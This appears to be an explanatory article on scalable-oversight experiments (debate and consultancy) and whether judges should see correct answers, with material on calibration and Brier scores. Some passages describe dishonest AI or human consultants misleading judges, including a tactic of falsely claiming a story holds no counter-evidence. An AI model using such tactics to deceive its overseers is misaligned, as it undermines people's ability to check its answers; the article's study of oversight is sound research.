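# Revealing correct answers to human judges in AI oversight experiments

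## Oversight experiments and the choice to reveal answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Developers train many current systems on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one may reward the false one. Researchers have proposed several procedures, called protocols, to help such raters. In debate, two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single expert or AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers test protocols in experiments where people act as judges, and they have to decide whether to tell a judge the correct answer after a judgment.

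Researchers can't check a judge's work on a question whose answer nobody knows. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) works around this with a design called sandwiching, taken from a 2021 proposal. Researchers pick a task at which an AI model already does better than typical people but worse than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only evaluate the result at the end. For instance, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that specialists can still catch their mistakes.

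Most experiments simplify the design further by replacing the specialists with an answer key, the set of answers that the researchers treat as correct. The questions are usually multiple choice, so that scoring is mechanical and the researchers know how accurate random guessing would be (50% with two options).

The judge must also lack knowledge that the experts have. In a common arrangement described in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue about it before a judge who has not. Bowman and colleagues instead gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about. Some participants do not have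 this gap in knowledge. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others averaged 57% and 49% on the same tasks.

With an answer key, researchers can measure how a protocol affects judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The answers in the key can be controversial. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment with claims about COVID-19, in which some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others doubted it. Revealing an answer to a judge who doubts the consensus may not work as feedback, since the judge can conclude that the key is wrong.

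### One trial, from question to judgment

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran trials that follow a common pattern. Each of their 192 participants answered four questions with two options each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. A trial went as follows:

1. The participant read the question and made an unaided guess, with a probability attached.
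2. Half of the participants read two arguments from a language model, one for each option. The others skipped this step.
3. The participant questioned a language model freely in a chat window, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always.
4. The participant gave a final answer with a new probability, and moved on.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant put more than 50% on the right option. Accuracy rose from 55% at the first guess to 71% at the end, still below the 75% the model achieved alone. Researchers need the first guess to separate what the judge learned during the trial from what the judge already knew.

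This sequence does not require the judge to see the answer key. Researchers can show it at several points, and the point they choose determines which of the study judgments (those that count in the main results) the answer can influence.

| When the judge learns the answer | Study judgments that it can influence |
|---|---|
| After each practice judgment | All of them, through habits formed in training |
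| After each study judgment | Every one after the first |
| After a block of study judgments | Those in later blocks |
| After the whole study | None |
| Never | None |

Bowman and colleagues showed the correct answer after each study judgment, as did Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an experiment at New York University. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so seeing the answer could not influence a later one. The original form of sandwiching comes closest to revealing answers after a block, because the non-experts work until they are satisfied, the specialists then give their verdict, and a new cycle can begin.

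Revealing the correct answer after every study judgment changes judges while their accuracy is still being measured. A judge makes the fortieth judgment after seeing 39 answers, but a single accuracy figure averages it with the first, made after seeing none. If two questions draw on the same story, the answer to one may also give away the answer to the other. Revealing answers only during practice avoids the first problem because the training ends before scoring begins, but the study still measures trained judges.

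### Outcome, performance and environmental feedback

Telling a judge the answer is only one way of giving feedback. Stone and Opel (2000) separate feedback into three kinds in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, drawing on an earlier distinction by Benson and Önkal in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*.

Outcome feedback tells the judge whether a particular judgment was correct, for example "The right answer to that question was B." Performance feedback summarises the judge's record over many items, in a statement such as "You were right on 70% of the answers you rated at 90%." Environmental feedback is information about the task itself. Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. In an oversight experiment, the judge might be told "This model is reliable on historical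 facts and poor at arithmetic." Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants worked out this pattern for themselves.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a judge's confidence was justified. Someone who says 90% and turns out to be wrong was not necessarily overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong on one in ten such judgments in the long run. To detect overconfidence from outcomes alone, the judge would have to keep a tally of them. Performance feedback provides only this tally, while environmental feedback provides only hints about how to tell true answers from false ones.

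Experimenters often combine outcome feedback with performance feedback. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Onkal and Muradoglu (1995) had students forecast share prices in four weekly sessions. Between sessions, one group received only the actual closing prices, while the performance feedback group received the prices and a set of scores. Comparing such groups shows the effect of adding scores to outcomes, but not the effect of scores alone. In oversight research, a researcher can use the answer key privately to tell a judge that she is overconfident without revealing the answer to any individual question.

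### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Measuring a judge only by the share of correct answers ignores confidence, which is useful in oversight because a supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the doubtful ones for further checking. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 on a 100-point scale, accuracy after debate rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but they had to discard almost three quarters of the judgments.

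A judge is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, she is right on 70% of the answers she rates at 70%. Measuring calibration requires judges to state probabilities, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did. Carro and colleagues collected ratings from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", which show which judgments a judge is more confident in but not how often she expects to be right.

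Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give different probabilities to true and false answers. Stone and Opel borrow the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn is a boy at 50%. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, since about half of newborns are boys, but has no discrimination. A judge who gives 95% to every true answer and 85% to every false one discriminates perfectly, but she is badly calibrated because 85% is far too high for answers that are never right.

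Help from an AI system can make people more accurate but less well calibrated. Bowman and colleagues found that people answering specialised exam questions were right 57% of the time unaided and 75% of the time when working with an AI model. With the model, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from 6 to 12 percentage points.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each judgment, take the probability f that the judge gave to an event, and let d be 1 if the event was true and 0 if it was not. The score for that judgment is (f − d)², and the Brier score is the average over all judgments. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the version is the same.)

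Suppose a judge is 90% confident in every answer and right on 70% of them. Each correct answer costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

If the same judge gives the same answers with 70% confidence, the average becomes

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The score has improved although accuracy is still 70%. Someone who said 50% to every question would also get the first score, so the judge's overconfidence had cancelled the whole benefit of being right more often than chance.

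The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.

To compute them, researchers group the judgments by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that were true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of true events. It is subtracted because more discrimination is better. Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of true events.

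The example divides differently depending on what the probability refers to. Stone and Opel distinguish an internal event ("my answer is correct") from an external one ("option A is correct"). The external rows below are for a case where A is right half the time and the judge does equally well whether A is right or wrong.

| Event | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
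|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My answer is correct | 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| My answer is correct | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Option A is correct | 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Option A is correct | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With either event, the whole gain of 0.04 comes from calibration. With the external event, the judge has some discrimination because, on average, she gives option A a higher probability when it is right than when it is wrong. With the internal event she has none, because she cannot tell which of her answers are right, and a supervisor who kept only her confident judgments would keep all of them or none. Stone and Opel recommend the external event as the fairer test of whether a person can tell two outcomes apart, and the definition of discrimination above follows theirs. The internal event also matters if the plan is to sort judgments by confidence.

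Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of probabilistic forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can always fix calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. If claims that a judge rates 90% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time, an experimenter can relabel those ratings as 70%. Working out the correction requires many questions with known answers. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the standard decomposition of the Brier score requires rounded probabilities and gives biased estimates of its components. Four questions per person, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, are far too few to describe one judge's calibration, although researchers can pool judgments across people.

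Their results also illustrate why a Brier score needs to be broken into its components. Judges who read the paired arguments were right slightly more often than the others (73% against 69%, a difference that may be due to chance) but had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329). The overall score cannot show whether their probabilities were worse in calibration, discrimination or both.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a person gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes p and reports f, her expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, if the penalty were the distance between f and the outcome, a judge who believed 70% would do best by claiming 100%. The logarithmic score, which Michael and colleagues used, is also proper and punishes confident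 errors much more heavily. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that proper scores in general, not only the Brier score, divide into parts for calibration and discrimination.

A proper scoring rule rewards a judge for reporting her true belief, but if she wrongly believes 90%, she will still report 90%. To learn that the figure should be 70%, she needs feedback based on an answer key, either individual answers or a summary of her record. This feedback may make judges more accurate, better calibrated and more willing to make an effort, and an experiment with poorly prepared judges could make a good protocol look useless. Yet people who oversee systems more capable than themselves will often have no answer key, and Bowman and colleagues describe the aim of this research as oversight that works "on the first attempt", without expert correction. Revealing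 answers may therefore improve the judges in an experiment but also make them unlike the judges who will oversee AI systems in practice.

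## What oversight experiments have told their judges

Oversight researchers have not settled on one policy for telling judges the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues and Michael and colleagues revealed every answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their judges feedback only during training.

| Study | Judges | Feedback on study judgments |
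|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10, of whom the researchers excluded 2 | Correct answer after each judgment |
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also acted as debaters | Correct answer after every session, a leaderboard, and group reviews of sessions that went wrong |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, selected from 30 | None, because feedback ended with the initial training |
| Carro and colleagues | 507, with one session each | None described, and no later session for it to influence |

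None of these researchers compared judges who saw the correct answers with similar judges who did not, so their results show how well judges did under each policy but not how much the feedback helped.

### Feedback after every session

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment all worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions on difficult questions about science fiction stories. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations that the debaters or consultant chose to provide, not the full story. She stated a probability for each answer at the start and again after every round, then decided whether to continue.

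When the judge ended the session, everyone involved saw the correct answer and filled in a form. The form asked the judge to explain why she had been right or wrong and to rate how sound her reasoning had been. The participants learned who else had taken part only after filling in the form. Each person judged at most one question about any story, so that seeing the answer to one question could not reveal the answer to another.

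The judge also received a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. All scores are negative or zero, and higher is better. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer scored −1. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, she scored −0.15 with 90% on the correct answer and −0.01 with 99% on it. If she put 99% on the wrong answer, she scored −6.64.

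The penalty gave the judge a reason to end a session before the debaters had quoted most of the story. At 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it would raise her confidence by about two percentage points. Before she committed to a judgment, a graph showed her the score she would get if either answer turned out to be correct. The researchers ranked participants by average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour regardless of score.

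The researchers also held regular meetings to review sessions that had gone wrong, but discussed a story only after every participant had finished with it. Judges exchanged practical advice, such as asking a consultant for evidence against the other answer, or asking an AI debater to summarise the whole story, since a model arguing for the wrong answer might reveal the right one. Consultants also received advice, including a tip that a dishonest consultant could claim the story contained no evidence for the opposite answer.

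These judges therefore received all three kinds of feedback described earlier. The revealed answers were outcome feedback, the leaderboard was a form of performance feedback, and the meetings gave environmental feedback about which signs to trust. The experiment cannot separate their effects. Judges could also learn little about their calibration from the leaderboard, because a judge with a poor average could not tell from it whether she had chosen too many wrong answers, been too confident or let sessions run too long.

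### The equilibrium argument

Michael and colleagues defend immediate feedback in a footnote. They wanted judges to adjust their strategy after mistakes and become as effective as possible. They hoped this would bring them close to measuring, even with limited data, "the Nash equilibrium between humans in debate".

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own. For example, a judge might always believe the debater with more quotations. Dishonest debaters notice this and fill their speeches with irrelevant quotations. The judge sees from the revealed answers that her rule no longer works, so she starts asking what each quotation proves. The debaters then change their approach again. The players reach an equilibrium when neither the judge nor any debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

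The equilibrium matters because developers would train AI debaters on a very large number of debates, and the training would favour any tactic that wins. Results from beginners could make debate look worse or better than it is. A new judge might fall for a trick she would recognise the second time, or she might do well only because the debaters had not yet discovered how to fool her.

This is a good reason to let judges learn, but the participants were probably still some way from an equilibrium. The 413 sessions averaged about 22 per judge, and only eight of those were debates between humans. Based on the accuracy in each condition, judges were wrong in about 84 sessions, which gave each of them only four or five mistakes to learn from over the whole study.

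The mistakes also suggest that participants had more to learn. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater had not made good use of important evidence. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies as well. If so, accuracy at equilibrium could be lower than they measured.

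A deeper problem with using feedback to approximate an equilibrium is that, if nobody reveals the correct answers, debaters can keep adapting to the judge while she has much less information with which to adapt to them. Debaters succeed by persuading the judge, so they can improve by watching her verdicts. The judge needs to be right, and she can't tell from her own verdicts whether she was. She may notice contradictions or catch a debater in a lie, but she can't count her mistakes.

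Khan and colleagues had AI debaters generate up to 32 candidate arguments, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive, without using the correct answers. With AI judges, this selection raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Whether debaters who adapt to a judge lower her accuracy therefore depends on the protocol. An experiment in which the judge also adapts, with the help of the answer key, may miss the cases in which they do.

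Michael and colleagues concede in the same footnote that feedback "will not necessarily be available" when AI debaters and judges train against each other, or when people use a finished debate system. For future work, they propose giving skilled human judges calibration training and continuous feedback on questions with known answers. Developers would use these judges' decisions to train an AI judge, which could then assess debates on questions without known answers. An experiment with feedback would resemble the human part of this procedure. The plan would still require checking that human judgments stay accurate and calibrated on unfamiliar subjects and very hard questions, which the researchers list as an open problem.

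### Accuracy and overconfidence with feedback

The results below include expected calibration error, which is like the calibration part of the Brier score except that the gaps between confidence and accuracy are not squared. The confidence bands here are 10 percentage points wide. A value of 0.11 means an average gap of 11 percentage points.

| Condition | Introduced | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
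|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | February 2023 | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | June 2023 | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | July 2023 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | July 2023 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The AI conditions are mainly of historical interest because they used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which debated poorly and often repeated quotations it had already given. Judges were more accurate when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). GPT-4's clumsy lying may be enough to explain this, but the judges had also met to discuss how to tell when AI models are lying.

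The calibration figures need some caution because small samples inflate calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge makes 15 judgments at 75% confidence. By chance alone, her accuracy on them will typically differ from 75% by about 9 percentage points, and a gap in either direction counts as error. Human debate had the most sessions, so part of its apparent advantage in calibration may come from its larger sample.

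In all four conditions, judges remained overconfident when they gave an answer a probability of 90% to 100%. Even in human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were correct only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

The scoring rule penalized this kind of overconfidence heavily. A judge who says 99% every time and is right in 88% of cases scores −0.81 on average, before any penalty for length. Saying 88% every time would raise that average to −0.53, a difference larger than the penalty for five extra rounds.

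In three of the four conditions the average score was below −1, so judges would have scored higher by saying 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds, which Michael and colleagues give as the reason, cannot fully explain the result for human consultancy. Those sessions lasted four rounds on average, for a penalty of at most 0.20 points. Without the penalty the average would be −1.04, still below the score for saying 50%. Judges chose the right answer in about three quarters of these sessions, but they lost more points from confident mistakes than they gained from being right.

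Every judge received the feedback, so nobody knows whether it reduced their overconfidence, increased it or had no effect. The same problem applies to Bowman and colleagues' participants, whose calibration worsened when they worked with an AI model even though they saw every answer.

Overconfidence might survive feedback partly because a single judge learns the outcomes of too few of her high-confidence judgments. If she makes ten judgments with 95% confidence and her true accuracy is 88%, she would make about one mistake on average, compared with half a mistake if she were perfectly calibrated. After ten revealed answers she can hardly tell whether she is overconfident, although the researchers can see the pattern when they combine everyone's judgments.

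### Unequal experience between conditions

Another problem, visible from the dates in the table, is that the number of answers judges had seen varied between conditions. Judges who had worked on the project since February had already seen the answers to months of debates when the first consultancies took place in June, and they had seen more by the time AI debaters were introduced in July. The number also varied between judges, because participants joined and left during the spring and summer and some worked much faster than others.

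It is unclear which protocol this favoured. Judges came to consultancy with more practice at weighing quotations and stating probabilities, which should have helped them and made debate's advantage look smaller. But they had practised on debates, and those habits may have served them badly when there was no opponent to expose a lie. The people acting as consultants also had months of practice at deceiving judges. The group reviews added another imbalance. They became regular only after participants had plenty of experience with human debates, and they mostly covered consultancy and AI debaters.

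Michael and colleagues tested whether changes in the group of judges could explain their main result, using a statistical model that allowed some judges to be better than others, both in general and in particular conditions. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.0487). The model had no term for how many answers a judge had seen before a session, so it can correct for having different judges in different conditions but not for the same judge changing over time.

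Michael and colleagues also don't mention feedback when they explain why their results differed from those of earlier experiments. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, judges could look at the story for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues point to three differences in their own design: debates had no fixed length, judges could question the debaters, and judges saw nothing of the story except quotations. They do not discuss what Parrish and colleagues told judges about the correct answers. Even if the policies differed, comparing the two sets of results could not show the effect of feedback, because so much else had changed.

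### No feedback after training

Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection but gave judges no feedback after initial training, "to reduce learning effects". This wording implies that judges did receive feedback during training, but does not specify whether this meant correct answers, scores or comments on their reasoning.

The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 after a test phase. They chose people who tended to agree with other judges and gave good explanations, and deliberately did not select for correct answers. They therefore didn't need an answer key to select judges, and could have used the same method in a project without one. The drawback is that judges can also agree because they share a mistake.

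These 21 judges practised for five weeks, making 2,362 judgments, or roughly 110 each, while the researchers tried out different debaters, instructions and argument lengths. In the main test, each judge then answered 47 questions over four weeks. Each worked with debate and consultancy about equally often, so they brought whatever they had learned from practice to both protocols. The researchers also randomised which answer came first and which one a consultant defended. A study that does reveal answers could use the same arrangement, which would prevent most of the imbalance in the New York University experiment.

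Judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. Debate was significantly better than consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the AI models (p = 0.048). Judges can therefore reach high accuracy without being told the answer after each judgment.

These judges are hard to compare with Michael and colleagues', who saw every answer but reached only 78% accuracy in AI debates. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and improved its arguments by choosing the most persuasive of 16 attempts. Michael and colleagues used only questions that earlier readers had said needed more than a sentence or two of context. Either difference could hide a benefit from feedback or make feedback look harmful.

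The comparison of confidence is even less reliable. Judges without feedback were underconfident in debates, while judges with feedback were overconfident when they stated confidence above 90%. But Khan and colleagues capped stated confidence at 95%, so a judge who felt certain and was right 98% of the time would count as underconfident. The cap also prevented the extreme claims that lost Michael and colleagues' judges so many points.

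Judges' confidence was a guide to their accuracy even without feedback. For the debates that judges read as transcripts, Khan and colleagues discarded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, which kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. They also report that judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, citing lower Brier scores. Those scores are weak evidence of better calibration, since judges who were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones would also have lower scores.

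Some mistakes can be corrected without feedback. Michael and colleagues' judges kept ending debates too early even though they saw the correct answer after each one. Khan and colleagues knew of this problem and fixed every debate at three rounds, so their judges could not end one early. In a later survey, none of these judges said they usually made up their minds after the first round. This kind of rule works equally well when nobody knows the answer, but someone has to discover the mistake first. Michael and colleagues discovered it by checking judgments against their answer key.

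### One session per person

In an experiment that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater and consultant. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so that one debate would not affect how a person judged the next. Eighty judged a consultancy and the others read a debate, in some cases followed by a discussion.

Carro and colleagues contrast their experiment with the study of claims about COVID-19 by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The contrast implies that participants in that study judged more than one debate, but Carro and colleagues do not mention whether those participants saw the correct answers between debates. Judging repeatedly can change how people judge, whether or not they see the answers. Someone who finds the first debate confusing may read the second more carefully, and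 if she has learned that her first answer was wrong, she may trust the next debater less.

Carro and colleagues do not describe telling participants the correct answer at any point in their procedure. Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, they answered an attention-check question, which the researchers had worded to avoid hinting at either position. Finally, they chose a statement and rated their confidence again.

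This shows unusually clearly how a protocol affects people who have had no feedback. After a debate, 20.7% of participants switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4.3% switched the other way. After a consultancy, 20.0% switched to the true statement and 22.5% switched to the false one.

Average confidence on the 100-point scale rose from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though the consultancy group had not become more accurate. Participants in that group had no way to discover that their new confidence was unjustified. In a longer study with feedback, this overconfidence might shrink as participants learned the answers, and researchers would then underestimate how badly consultancy misleads people who never see an answer.

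Some participants discussed the question with other people after the debate and then answered again. Overseers without an answer key could also get this kind of feedback, since it consists only of other judges' opinions. The discussion made little difference to accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Accuracy after debate was much lower here (57.6%) than in the two experiments with science fiction stories, but the lack of feedback is only one of many possible reasons. Debaters in those two experiments could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, a check that Carro and colleagues' participants did not have. About half of these participants also started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, whereas readers of an unfamiliar story have no reason to favour either answer.

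Taking one judgment from each person also requires many more participants. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to obtain 507 usable responses, while Khan and colleagues collected almost twice as many judgments in their main test from 21 people. The design also measures only first attempts by newcomers. People who oversee AI systems as a job would make many judgments and might develop good or bad habits through practice, even if nobody ever told them an answer. A single session cannot show those habits.

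## How feedback changes confidence in laboratory experiments

For decades, psychologists have given some people feedback on their judgments and others none, then checked whose confidence ends up closer to their accuracy. The oversight studies left out this comparison. Participants in the psychology experiments judge general knowledge questions, football games, works of art or blood cells. Nobody argues with them or tries to mislead them, so the results are easier to interpret than those of a debate experiment but less directly applicable to one.

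The effect of feedback on overconfidence depends heavily on the form of the feedback. Summaries of a person's record have reduced overconfidence fairly consistently. Correct answers alone have reduced it in some experiments, had no effect in others, and increased it in at least one.

### What a judge can learn from 20 answers

Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence on each of 20 questions, but in the long run is right on only 75% of the answers she rates that highly. She would make five errors on average, compared with two for a well-calibrated judge. The calibrated judge's errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.34, so five errors are only about 2.2 standard deviations above that judge's average. The overconfident judge has a 23% chance of making three or fewer errors, and a calibrated judge makes at least three in about a third of such runs.

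A single answer is much weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than a series of answers. A wrong answer is 2.5 times as likely if her true accuracy is 75% as it is if it is 90%. A right answer favours 90%, but only by a factor of 1.2. After 15 right answers and five wrong ones, the evidence favours 75% over 90% by about six to one, provided she has kept count. Most judges also spread their ratings over several levels, so 20 questions might include only four or five that a judge rated at 90%.

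Overconfidence of 15 percentage points is severe, and milder cases are harder to notice. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured average overconfidence of 5.7 points among 12 untrained adults. Chance alone typically moves a person's percentage of correct answers by about 10 points in either direction over 20 questions, but by only about 3 points over 200. A judge can therefore learn from a summary of 200 judgments that she is mildly overconfident, which she would be unlikely to notice as the answers arrived one at a time.

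### Training with summaries

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether such summaries work. Participants answered 200 two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session, each participant received a graph comparing her stated probabilities with how often she had been right, and her scores for Brier score, calibration and overconfidence. An experimenter discussed the results with her for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved, mostly after the first round of feedback. A three-session version produced the same pattern.

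The researchers never told these trainees the correct answer to any question. People can therefore become better calibrated without seeing individual answers.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of judgment, with modest improvement on several tasks and none on two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain there. The researchers could not explain why some people seemed to need no training.

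Their later experiment, the one with the 12 untrained adults, also included 15 people who had taken part in the training studies between three months and a year earlier. A third group was made up of eight experts, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, who had read the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

| Group | Correct answers | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Calibration error | Accuracy at which confidence would match it |
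|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 | 0.0118 | 78% |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 63% |
| Experts | 75% | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 58% |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, as in the Brier score. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points for untrained people and 7 for trained people. The effect of the training seems to have lasted, but the comparison has weaknesses. Eight of the 24 original trainees did not take part, and the researchers asked the trained group and the experts, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible.

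The last column shows a more serious problem. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Each group therefore has a level of difficulty at which its confidence happens to match its accuracy. The trained group's level was 63% correct, close to its scores on this test and in its last training session (67%). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may just have been lucky that the test was about as hard as its training. The untrained group might have been better calibrated on an easier test where people got 78% right.

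They checked this by splitting the questions into an easy half and a hard half. Across everyone, accuracy was 81% on the easy half and 58% on the hard half. If judges had responded perfectly to difficulty, their confidence would have risen as much as their accuracy from the hard half to the easy half. The trained group's confidence rose by only 0.30 points for every point of accuracy, compared with 0.37 for untrained people and 0.60 for experts. Training had made people less confident in general, but no better at noticing which questions were hard. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) similarly interprets the training gains as simple adjustments to the probabilities people state.

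In an oversight experiment that trains judges on practice questions, judges who were well calibrated at the end of practice may be overconfident if the study questions are harder and underconfident if they are easier. Matching the difficulty of the two sets avoids this problem within the experiment, but gives little evidence of how the same judges would do on much harder questions later.

### Knowing your record and knowing the subject

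Telling a judge that she is overconfident can improve her calibration without teaching her which answers are right. Benson and Önkal showed this in an experiment where participants made 55 football forecasts in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, participants who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly by becoming less overconfident, but did not get better at discrimination, which is telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Another group received scores for discrimination and did not improve on any measure.

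Stone and Opel then compared performance feedback with environmental feedback on the same task. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to look at slides of artworks and state the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and then judged 100 new slides.

Students in the performance feedback group each received a calibration graph of their first 100 judgments and a few minutes of individual advice that emphasized avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. They kept the graph and their notes for the second test. The environmental feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, practised on 20 slides they had already seen, and also kept their notes. The control group did an unrelated task.

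| Slides | Feedback | Overconfidence before and after (points) | Discrimination before and after | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Performance | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard | Environmental | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard | None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy | Performance | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
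| Easy | Environmental | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy | None | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. On hard slides, the reduction was barely significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.05), and on easy slides the difference could be due to chance. The students became less overconfident mostly by avoiding the ends of the scale. Students in the other two groups chose 0% and 100% more often than any other rating, whereas those with performance feedback mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. The experimenters had advised them to be wary of extremes, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from that advice rather than from seeing their own record.

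The lecture had nearly the opposite effect. Students got more slides right and discriminated better, but on easy slides their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake. The students knew they had learned something, had no way to tell how much, and assumed it was a lot. The lecture may have encouraged this by presenting the features of each period as if they were firm rules.

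Teaching people about a subject seemed to improve their calibration in an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977, but they attributed the improvement to the task having become easier. People who had studied samples of European and American handwriting could tell them apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people without this training, and were also better calibrated. Accuracy of 51% is barely better than guessing, and people are usually overconfident on tasks that hard.

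Another exception is Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), who found that performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Their participants produced their own answers to general knowledge questions, and the analysis left out unanswered questions, which made up more than a third of the total. Stone and Opel suspect that the improvement was an artefact. The feedback may have led people to use more levels of the probability scale, which raises the discrimination score even if they know no more.

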